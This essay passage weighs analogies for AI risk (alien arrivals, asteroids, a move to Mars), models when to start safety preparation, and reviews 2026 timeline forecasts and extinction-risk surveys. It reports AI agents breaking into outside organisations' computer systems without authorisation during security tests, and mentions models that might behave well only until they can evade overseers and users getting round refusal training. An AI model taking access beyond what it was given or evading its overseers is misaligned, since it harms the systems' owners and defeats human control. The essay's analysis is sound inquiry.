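Failed forecasts add to the uncertainty. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that machines would do better within five years. There is now a shortage of radiologists. The sceptics have had to revise their views too. In about 2021 Mitchell told Steven Strogatz, a mathematician who hosts the Quanta podcast, that AI systems couldn't transfer their brilliance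 beyond the field they were trained for. When he asked in 2026 whether this was still true, she said she no longer knew how to apply the idea to models trained on nearly everything. She also said she would never have dreamed that training on human data could get AI this far.

Successive AI models give people much better information than a message from space would, but they cause less alarm. A message announcing an alien fleet would give people a deadline for their preparations. Users of the latest model have seen nothing terrible follow from the one before it, and can always put off preparing until the next. The evidence is also weakest for the most capable systems. A model too weak to evade its overseers may behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a successor that could evade them would behave.

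### What developers can do, and what they will do

AI developers can examine how their systems work and retrain them, which nobody could do with an alien visitor. They can also decide not to build the next system. If these powers were reliable, the alien argument would lose most of its force.

Probing and retraining AI systems are both only partly reliable. Mitchell argues that these systems needn't be black boxes, since researchers can probe them in many ways, but she also says that the study of their internal mechanisms is at a very early stage. Developers train their systems extensively to refuse dangerous requests, but users still get round the training with cleverly worded prompts.

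Competition makes it harder to refuse to build the next system. Hinton told his New York audience that if he had stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he would just build a huge computer. If he cared about the future of humanity, he would try many different approaches in the hope of developing better beings. He thinks the companies are doing the former, and that a race to make the smartest possible AI will produce beings that aren't nice to us.

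Hinton has also called the AI revolution inevitable, but he thinks people can still influence the character of superintelligence even if they can't prevent its arrival. He complains that hardly anyone is working on this, and has suggested that companies give AI something like a mother's instincts towards humans. His comparison of AI to an invasion fleet conveys his alarm but is a poor way to recommend this remedy, because nobody can bring up the crew of an approaching fleet to be kinder.

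Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that companies may cut corners on safety to beat their rivals, but they argue that many industries have had this problem and that regulators have dealt with it one industry at a time. It is reasonable to expect the same of AI where accidents are small enough to learn from. That approach doesn't help with an accident that nobody recovers from, though they would say that people can prevent one by not giving untested systems enough power to cause it.

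In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, without authorisation. People who use the alien analogy can point out that the agents got access nobody had given them, even though staff at both AI companies worry about this danger. Critics can answer that people had set the agents their tasks, that Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and that the companies could stop the systems once they knew, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training.

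Both descriptions are accurate. The break-ins count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system will have only as much power as people choose to give it. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems are newcomers with purposes of their own, since the agents were working on tasks that people had set, though they did so in a harmful way. *Agentic tool* fits them better than either *alien* or *normal technology*, as long as *tool* isn't taken to imply that a system stays within the limits its owner sets.

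### An argument or only a picture?

Barnett thinks people should argue about training, testing and competition without mentioning aliens. He collected ten comparisons that writers and researchers had used for AI, including octopuses, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice, and complained that audiences mistake them for arguments. He thinks the speakers often intend them as arguments too. Listeners come away feeling that somebody has a specific and credible model of how future AI will behave, when nobody has one.

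One of Barnett's examples comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may tear your face off as an adult however well you bring it up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature could turn on its owner, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to turn on us, because Cotra has given no reason to think AI will be more like the chimpanzee than like the dog.

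He makes the same complaint about the word "alien", which to him suggests beings who share no history or concepts with us and who, as in the films, will stop at nothing to get what they want. He thinks it's an open question whether future AI will have any of these features, and he objects to implying them through a single word. He also sees a double standard, because in his experience people who worry about AI object when he compares it to domesticated animals but let comparisons with aliens pass, even though humans have met many domesticated animals and no aliens.

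Barnett's readers disagreed with him at length. The most persuasive reply was that he should criticise particular uses of analogies rather than the analogies themselves. Future AI will be like aliens in some ways, like pets in others and like today's chatbots in still others, so there is little point in asking which it resembles overall. A physics textbook may compare electromagnetic fields to a shaking string, and nobody objects that fields lack a string's other properties. The test of an analogy is whether the speaker has a specific point and whether the comparison supports it.

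By this standard, Scott Alexander's starship and Harris's message from space are much better analogies than Hinton's invasion fleet, because each counters one specific bad reason for staying calm. The word "invasion" implies hostility, which Hinton would otherwise have to argue for.

Barnett accepted much of this, and he had never said people should stop using analogies entirely. But he thinks listeners form the unwanted pictures even when the speaker intends only a narrow point, and that the speaker can't easily prevent this.

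Other readers said Barnett was relying on analogy himself. The future he describes, in which AIs come into our society and fill human-shaped gaps in it, sounds a lot like a description of children, and one reader thought it was reassuring mainly for that reason. Barnett answered that he had clearly marked the passage as a picture, not an argument. Another reader objected to his calling it a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. The reader said that an extrapolation without a detailed model is just a less direct way of reasoning by analogy, and that an open analogy at least shows people what they are accepting. Barnett said he hoped to supply a detailed model later, and that his complaint about analogies didn't depend on it. He is right about that, but until somebody has such a model, people will keep comparing future AI with something they know.

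One reader preferred aliens to chatbots as a comparison because we know nothing about aliens. We can easily imagine friendly ones, hostile ones, or ones that take no interest in us, so the comparison is unlikely to give anyone a detailed false belief. People who reason from today's familiar chatbots, however, may assume that the next systems will be just as manageable. Barnett doubted that the word "alien" is that neutral. Neither had evidence about what listeners imagine when they hear it.

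Even a good comparison can mislead. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) describes training a neural network as more like human learning than like ordinary statistics. That suggests a network should learn much better when its training data is carefully ordered, as teachers order lessons for children, but the author had seen no convincing demonstration that it does. The comparison was still useful because it gave researchers something to test. One of Barnett's readers recommended using all AI analogies as a source of ideas to check, and never as proof.

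### Two meanings of "alien"

Researchers who call AI an "alien intelligence" often mean that it works in a way unfamiliar to us. Unlike Hinton's fleet, an alien intelligence in this sense needn't be powerful or intend to take over the planet. Mitchell uses the phrase this way and usually keeps it in quotation marks. She took the idea for her keynote from the psychologist Michael Frank, who asks his readers to imagine a scientist meeting an alien intelligence for the first time and wanting to know whether it shares our concepts and understands other minds. Frank points out that psychologists have asked such questions about human children for years. Babies are alien in this sense but aren't a threat to the planet, so a speaker who concludes that AI is dangerous because it is strange has switched from one meaning to the other.

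Mitchell worries that people misread minds unlike their own. She shows a photograph of a monkey that seems to be smiling, then explains that this expression signals terror in monkeys. Calling AI "alien" may protect people from this mistake by reminding them not to expect human feelings behind human-sounding sentences. But the word still suggests an individual with a mind of its own, and Mitchell thinks this assumption needs more scrutiny than it gets. It leads scientists to give chatbots IQ tests. It also lets Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defend training on copyrighted books by comparing it to his own reading of textbooks, a comparison nobody could use to defend a library's copying.

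She traces part of the trouble to the field's name. In the 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wanted to call it "complex information processing", but "artificial intelligence" became the standard name. Few people would have compared something called complex information processing to an alien arrival. Mitchell had made a related objection to Russell before chatbots were common, writing in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019) that talk of superhuman AI is "plagued by flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence."

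When we are unsure whether something has a mind, there is a case for assuming it does. Freire and colleagues describe a theory that humans evolved to detect agents too readily because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush. One of Barnett's readers reasoned similarly about AI: if we wrongly expect a catastrophe, we lose time and a lot of benefits, but if we wrongly expect none, we die. This is a good reason to investigate the risk, but how much to give up for safety depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what we would lose through delay.

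### Which premises need aliens

The premises of the argument reconstructed from Russell, Harris and Hinton would be true of any newcomer more capable than humans. Some versions add features that only visitors from space would have.

| Claim | Does AI have to be alien? | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something more capable than humans is coming | No | Progress continues far enough |
| We can't be sure what it will aim at | No | Training doesn't reliably fix a system's aims |
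| We have notice and can use it | No | Work on today's models still helps with later ones |
| It will come on a known date | Yes | Nothing, since AI has no such date |
| It will come whatever we do | Yes | Nobody with the power to stop it will use that power |
| It brings its own power | Yes | People give it access, or it takes access |

Someone who rejects the alien picture can therefore still accept the first three claims, which are enough to justify research on alignment and better tests. To show that a catastrophe is likely, a speaker also has to explain how a system that is owned by people and depends on them for electricity would gain power over them.

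Kind's list of the dangers of an alien invasion helps to separate the two kinds of claim. Many of the dangers come from how humans have treated other species. Alien germs could cause disease only if the visitors are alive, and torture is a danger only if they are cruel. But a stronger species can destroy a weaker one's habitat without any cruelty, as with Harris's ants. Humans have done this to animals that share their planet and much of their evolutionary history, so a common origin did not protect the weaker side. The reply that AI learned everything from us is therefore an incomplete answer to the alien argument. A promise never to let AI have that much power would be a complete answer if people could be relied on to keep it.

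## What does the asteroid show about when to start preparing?

The alien argument assumes that people have been warned of superintelligence early enough to do something useful about it. Some AI researchers thought the warning had come so early that the danger could wait. The best-known version of this view came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years people may have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

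Ng repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer he wrote on Quora, where he pointed out that we haven't even landed on Mars yet. Fortune (2016) reported that he made the same remark about killer robots at a conference that March, and added that he didn't mind other people forming committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to join one. Sam Harris answered this remark about Mars in his TED talk.

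Ng had a technical reason for thinking the danger was distant. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He told Splinter that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he didn't know how anyone could work on it productively. He thought job losses were the bigger worry.

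He was therefore claiming both that the danger is far off and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Stuart Russell answered the claim about distance with an asteroid. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article from October 2019 based on *Human Compatible*, asks readers to suppose that we detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Would we wait until 2068 to start working on a solution? Russell expected a worldwide emergency project instead, because nobody could say in advance how much time the work would need. (Max Tegmark's asteroid, which came later, is about whether people listen to such a warning at all.)

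Russell also thought that the comparison with Mars was wrong. Ng's remark sounds convincing partly because hardly anyone expects billions of people to move to Mars. Companies and governments, however, already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. Russell thought this was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what we would breathe, drink or eat there.

His two analogies differ in whether people control the timing. The asteroid will arrive in 2069 whether or not anyone is ready, but people planning a move to Mars can delay the launch until they have worked out how to breathe there.

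### Arrival date minus preparation time

When to start preparing for a danger such as an asteroid depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. Let *T* be the number of years until impact, *P* the years that preparation takes, and *s* the years people wait before they start. They fail if *s* + *P* is greater than *T*. If they knew *T* and *P*, they could safely wait *T* − *P* years. They usually know neither, so they have to estimate how likely they are to fail for each possible starting date and decide how much risk to accept.

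Suppose, for example, that an asteroid will hit in exactly 50 years, and that preparation takes between 10 and 60 years, with all lengths in that range equally likely. People who start now fail only if preparation takes more than 50 years, which happens 20% of the time. If they start after 20 years, with 30 years left, they fail 60% of the time. If they start after 40 years, with 10 years left, they always fail. Each year of waiting adds two percentage points to the chance of failure.

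A planner who relied on the average preparation time of 35 years would think it safe to wait 15 years, and would then fail half the time.

The rule doesn't always favour Russell. If AI could not become dangerous for 300 years, and preparation took 60 years at most, people could wait 240 years without losing anything. Russell's asteroid is a good answer to Ng only if Ng might be wrong that the danger is centuries away. Ng himself said he didn't know whether it was hundreds or thousands of years away. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the danger is 300 years away but allows a 10% chance that it is 50 years away. With the same preparation times as before, she fails 2% of the time if she starts now and 6% of the time if she waits 20 years. That difference of four percentage points matters a great deal for a danger that could kill everybody, though it may not matter much for an ordinary one.

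### When nobody knows the date

Astronomers can calculate from an asteroid's orbit when it would arrive, but nobody can calculate when the danger from AI would arrive. If the range of preparation times stays the same and the danger is equally likely to arrive in 10, 30 or 50 years, people who start now fail 60% of the time on average. They fail every time if it arrives in 10 years, 60% of the time if it arrives in 30, and 20% of the time if it arrives in 50. Starting ten years later raises the average to about 73%.

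| When people start | Chance of failure, arrival in 50 years | Chance of failure, arrival in 10, 30 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 60% |
| After 10 years | 40% | 73% |
| After 20 years | 60% | 87% |
| After 40 years | 100% | 100% |

Someone who feels sure the asteroid will arrive in 50 years, and waits 20 years to start preparing, thinks she is accepting a 60% chance of failure. If the date is as uncertain as in the last column, the chance is 87%.

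An uncertain date doesn't always make an early start more valuable, and in this example it makes it less so. A ten-year delay lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points when the asteroid is known to be 50 years away, but by only about 13 when the date is uncertain, because the asteroid might then arrive in ten years, and even people who start now would fail. The possibility of an early arrival is a reason to hurry only if people can do something useful in the time they would have. It is also a reason to look for quicker, cruder protections alongside the full solution that takes decades.

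### What early work has to be worth

These calculations treat every year of preparation as equally useful, whenever it happens. This conflicts with Ng's claim that nobody can work productively on the problem yet, and the asteroid analogy is a poor answer to him. Engineers already know that an asteroid is a rock in orbit, so even their first year of work would address the right problem, whereas people preparing for a technology that nobody has built may work on the wrong one.

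Russell's article may contain an example. He blames the danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. But developers train today's chatbots on human writing, then on people's choices between answers. A researcher who spent 2019 studying objectives that programmers write down may therefore have learned less that applies to chatbots than she hoped.

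In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that the benefit of such work depends greatly on when people do it. "Nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing a distant danger in detail, favours working later. Ord weighs this against the value of setting a field's course, improving one's own skills and helping the field to grow, which all do more good early because their effects last or build up. He also considers "serial depth", which concerns work whose steps must be done in sequence.

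We can put a price on nearsightedness in the invented example. Go back to the asteroid that will hit in 50 years, and compare starting now with starting after 20 years. Let each of the first 20 years of work be worth a fraction *w* of a later year. People who start now get the equivalent of 30 + 20*w* full years of work, while people who wait get 30. Each full year reduces the chance of failure by two percentage points, so starting now reduces it by 40*w* points:

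- If early work is as good as later work, the chance of failure falls from 60% to 20%.
- If an early year is worth a tenth of a later one, it falls from 60% to 56%.
- If early work is worthless, as Ng's remark suggests, it stays at 60%.

Whether starting now is worthwhile then depends on what it costs. If people would pay for 20 years of research to reduce the risk by one percentage point, a year of early research has to be worth more than a fortieth of a later year. That is a low bar, which seems reasonable for a danger to everyone, but someone who has no idea what to work on may still not meet it.

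Later work may also be more productive, because researchers may have better tools in 20 years and will have a clearer view of the technology, but they will get those benefits whether or not anyone starts now. If better tools make each of the 30 later years worth 1.2 years, those years produce the equivalent of 36 years of work, and any early work adds to that total. Early work is unnecessary only if tools improve so much that the later work is enough by itself. In the example, tools that doubled the value of each later year would be sufficient, because 30 years of work would then be worth 60. Anyone who expects AI systems to do most of the safety research just before it is needed is counting on an improvement of this kind.

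The better argument for waiting is that early work uses up money that would do more good later. Suppose the money saved in the first 20 years lets the later team work 20% faster, so that its 30 years of work are worth 36. Starting now is then better only if an early year is worth more than 0.3 of a later one. An economist might expect a gain of more than 20%, since the saved money would pay for a team two-thirds larger. But a larger team doesn't finish much sooner if the work has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each step has to wait for the result of the one before. Early work of that kind is hard to replace with money.

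Early work can also prepare people for later research on the final problem. If they spend the first 20 years training researchers and finding out which questions matter, and each of the next 30 years is 10% more productive as a result, they gain the equivalent of three years of later research. To match that, each year of direct research in the first 20 years would have to be worth 15% of a later year. Ord recommended more of this groundwork for the decade after 2014, which has now passed.

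People also learn how long a problem will take to solve by working on it. If they start now and learn after five years that deflecting the asteroid takes 55 years, their first plan has failed, but they have 45 years left to try another method or build shelters. If they wait 20 years to start, they will have only 25 years left when they learn this. This is the most convincing reply to Ng, because it applies even when early researchers have little idea what the solution will look like, as long as they know enough to start investigating.

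### AI timelines in 2026

Russell's fifty years were close to what many AI researchers expected at the time, though he himself expected AI to take longer. AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median answer was 2061, 45 years away. By December 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey. That survey drew 1,580 usable responses and probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question, and the median was 2098 when researchers were asked when machines could take over every occupation.

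Forecasts on the website Metaculus have shifted similarly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 paper, gave the site's forecast for artificial general intelligence as 2041. In March 2026, the median on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032. The forecast is very uncertain; when the median was July 2032, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. A separate question about a less demanding "weakly general" AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median of April 2028 in early 2026.

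The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that compares the predictions of AI specialists, the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The panel's experts are among the forecasters who expect slower progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters chose 2047. To meet the panel's demanding definition, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person to run.

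The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

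| Forecaster | What arrives | Date | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | September 2032 | March 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms most professionals | 2047, if before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
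| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms most professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | April to May 2026 |

Some of the gap exists because the forecasters answered different questions. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before most of a panel agrees that AI outperforms professionals in every occupation. The forecasters who expected faster progress also answered later, after new evidence had changed their minds. On 5 November the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model.

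Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Days later OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

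The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely too much on tests with clear right answers. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses tasks that staff at AI companies actually give to AI, measured by how long each would take a person. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on test scores are more than 30 times as long. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

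Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that 2027 is likely, but forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September. He also reports that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far, which fits Naam's point about real work.

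An asteroid's expected arrival date becomes more certain as astronomers observe it, but AI forecasts have moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* finds that forecasters tended to move their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made its dates for the automation of coding more than a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts hadn't changed much, but three months later they announced the jump to 2027. Anyone who plans around their latest date should expect it to move again.

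### Fifty years' notice, and much less

Russell granted the people he was arguing with a distant date, 2069, and showed that they should still start early. On current forecasts, most sceptics don't need a date that late. Even the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts 2050, which leaves less than half of Russell's fifty years. With the invented preparation times, people who started today and had 24 years would fail 72% of the time. This shows how much the reassurance of a "slow" forecast depends on quick preparation, but it isn't an estimate for AI, since nobody knows how long alignment takes and some researchers began years ago.

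If the AI Futures Project is right, the asteroid argument is out of date for a different reason. Advice to start before 2027 is no longer useful in late 2026, and research that takes decades won't be ready. If an asteroid were a year from impact, people would have to rely on the spacecraft and shelters they already had. But in the rule, the chance of failure depends only on the time between starting and arrival, so delaying the arrival by ten years helps as much as having started ten years earlier, provided that people use the extra time. Lifland and colleagues accordingly want the industry to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, and then want an international agreement. Their advice fits Russell's analogy of an unprepared move to Mars much better than his asteroid, because people can postpone a launch.

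The date is so uncertain that planning around a single forecast would be a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should spread their work across many possible dates. A safety researcher who believes both of them might continue a ten-year project while her colleagues work on protections for systems due for release next year. If no superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, some listeners will decide that the warnings were foolish, but Russell's argument would be unaffected because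 he made it for a danger fifty years away.

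## Do AI risk and asteroid risk rest on similar evidence and allow similar responses?

Russell gave his asteroid a date because he was arguing about when to start work, while the physicist Max Tegmark gave his a probability. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) asks readers to suppose that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading our way, and that half of them see at least a 10% chance that it will cause human extinction. Tegmark says you might expect humanity to throw itself into a mission to deflect it. Half of AI researchers had just given AI the same odds of causing extinction in a survey, but he thought the most influential responses were denial, mockery and resignation.

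The title refers to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to save the Earth, but celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that anything is coming distract the public. Its makers meant to satirise the response to climate change, but Tegmark thinks it suits AI even better. He rewrites 13 common remarks about AI as excuses for ignoring an asteroid. The table lists seven of them.

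| Excuse | What people say about AI | Could anyone say it of a real asteroid? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no asteroid" | Only brains can have human-level intelligence | Not for long, since others can look for themselves |
| "It won't hit us for a long time" | Human-level AI is decades away | Yes, if the orbit shows it |
| "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" | Bias, surveillance and job losses matter more | Yes |
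| "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" | AI will level off at human ability | No |
| "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | Superintelligence could make us rich and cure diseases | Only if somebody hoped to mine it |
| "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | America must get there before China | No |
| "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Nobody can stop AI development | Only if nobody could deflect it |

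The asteroid analogy is most useful to Tegmark against the excuse that talk of AI risk distracts from more pressing problems. Few people would tell astronomers to keep quiet about an incoming asteroid because climate change is more pressing, so someone who says this about AI presumably doubts that the danger is real. Tegmark needs arguments about AI itself to answer most of the other excuses. For example, he answers the claim that AI will level off at human ability with I. J. Good's point about machines that improve their own design.

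The excuses that AI is valuable and that China must be beaten to it would not ordinarily apply to an asteroid. Tegmark notes that the excuse about value also appears in the film *Don't Look Up*, but the screenwriters had to invent a technology billionaire who wants to mine the comet to give anyone a motive for leaving it on course.

### The survey behind "half"

Tegmark took his figure from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

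The median probability respondents gave the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance.

Tegmark claims more than the survey can support, although "half" is a fair rounding of 48%. At most 354 people, about 8% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, gave an answer of 10% or more. Nobody knows what the researchers who didn't reply think, or whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. "Extremely bad" can also include outcomes that some people survive.

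AI Impacts asked some of the respondents a more precise question, about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%. It asked others about the chance that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy may come from chance differences between the two groups, or from the well-known tendency to find a more specific story more likely. Only about 150 to 160 people answered each version.

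When AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome had dropped from 48% to 38%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes that result, along with higher figures from questions that named extinction or severe disempowerment. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of those outcomes above 10%, depending on which of three wordings they saw. The median answer to each wording was 5% or 10%. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends assigning the wordings at random because this shows how much they affect the answers.

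Correcting the figure barely weakens Tegmark's argument. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid even a 5% chance of wiping us out, hardly anyone would think we could ignore it. The bigger problem with the analogy is that nobody would estimate the risk from an asteroid by polling astronomers.

### How astronomers calculate a probability

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile photographed an asteroid that astronomers named 2024 YR4. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia measured its position over the following 12 hours, and that astronomers in Arizona found it in images from the day before. Soon afterwards, three monitoring centres in Europe and the United States each calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

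Each measurement of the asteroid's position is slightly inexact, so the measurements fit many slightly different orbits. Astronomers use the law of gravity to project those orbits forward to the day of the possible impact in 2032, which gives a region of space where the asteroid might be. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that Earth takes up.

This explains why the probability can rise even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 100 Earths long, with every place equally likely, and Earth is on the line. The chance of impact is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 32 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next measurements shorten the line until it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called the rise "an expected result" for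 this reason.

2024 YR4 followed this pattern. These are NASA's figures, most of them from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025):

| 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late January | Just over 1% |
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest chance of impact NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Astronomers couldn't see the asteroid for about a week around the full moon because the sky was too bright. When they resumed, it was so faint that they needed some of the largest telescopes in the world. Within days, the new measurements of its position lowered the estimated chance of impact to nearly zero.

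A smaller chance that it would hit the Moon remained, and grew to 4.3%. By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on Earth to see, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), one team calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to observe it during two short periods in February 2026. The telescope did observe it, and NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface, and NASA sees no significant risk to Earth for the next century.

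2024 YR4 is only about 60 metres across, much too small to threaten humanity, but the calculation works the same way for a big asteroid. Apophis is about 375 metres wide, and its estimated chance of hitting Earth reached nearly 3% in late 2004. Micheli and colleagues report that the alarm ended within days, when someone found the asteroid in archive images from three months earlier.

Astronomers don't have to trust one another's judgement, because each centre can calculate the chance of impact itself. On 18 February NASA put it at 3.1% and ESA at 2.8%. Six days later they agreed on 0.004%. In the AI survey, half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more and a quarter put it at zero. If astronomers disagreed that much about an asteroid, they would suspect a mistake in somebody's data. Tegmark's asteroid scenario therefore already resembles AI risk in one way, because the astronomers in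 it disagree as AI researchers do.

### Probabilities without an orbit

Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer to describe AI as a normal technology rather than an alien, argued in 2024 that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can convince a sceptic by citing past cases, offering a theory, or asking to be trusted.

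An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI in a similar way, from the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

They accept that asteroids are an exception to the rule that nobody can calculate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. No one has seen an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how rare large ones must be. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The frequency of impacts gives the chance that some large asteroid will hit Earth in a given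 century, while an orbit gives the chance that a particular one will. Both methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas AI risk depends on inventions and laws that don't exist yet.

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number indistinguishable from zero on the organisers' graph. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. By contrast, astronomers who were just as unsure about the asteroid 2024 YR4 in mid-February all changed their minds within a week, because they had new measurements.

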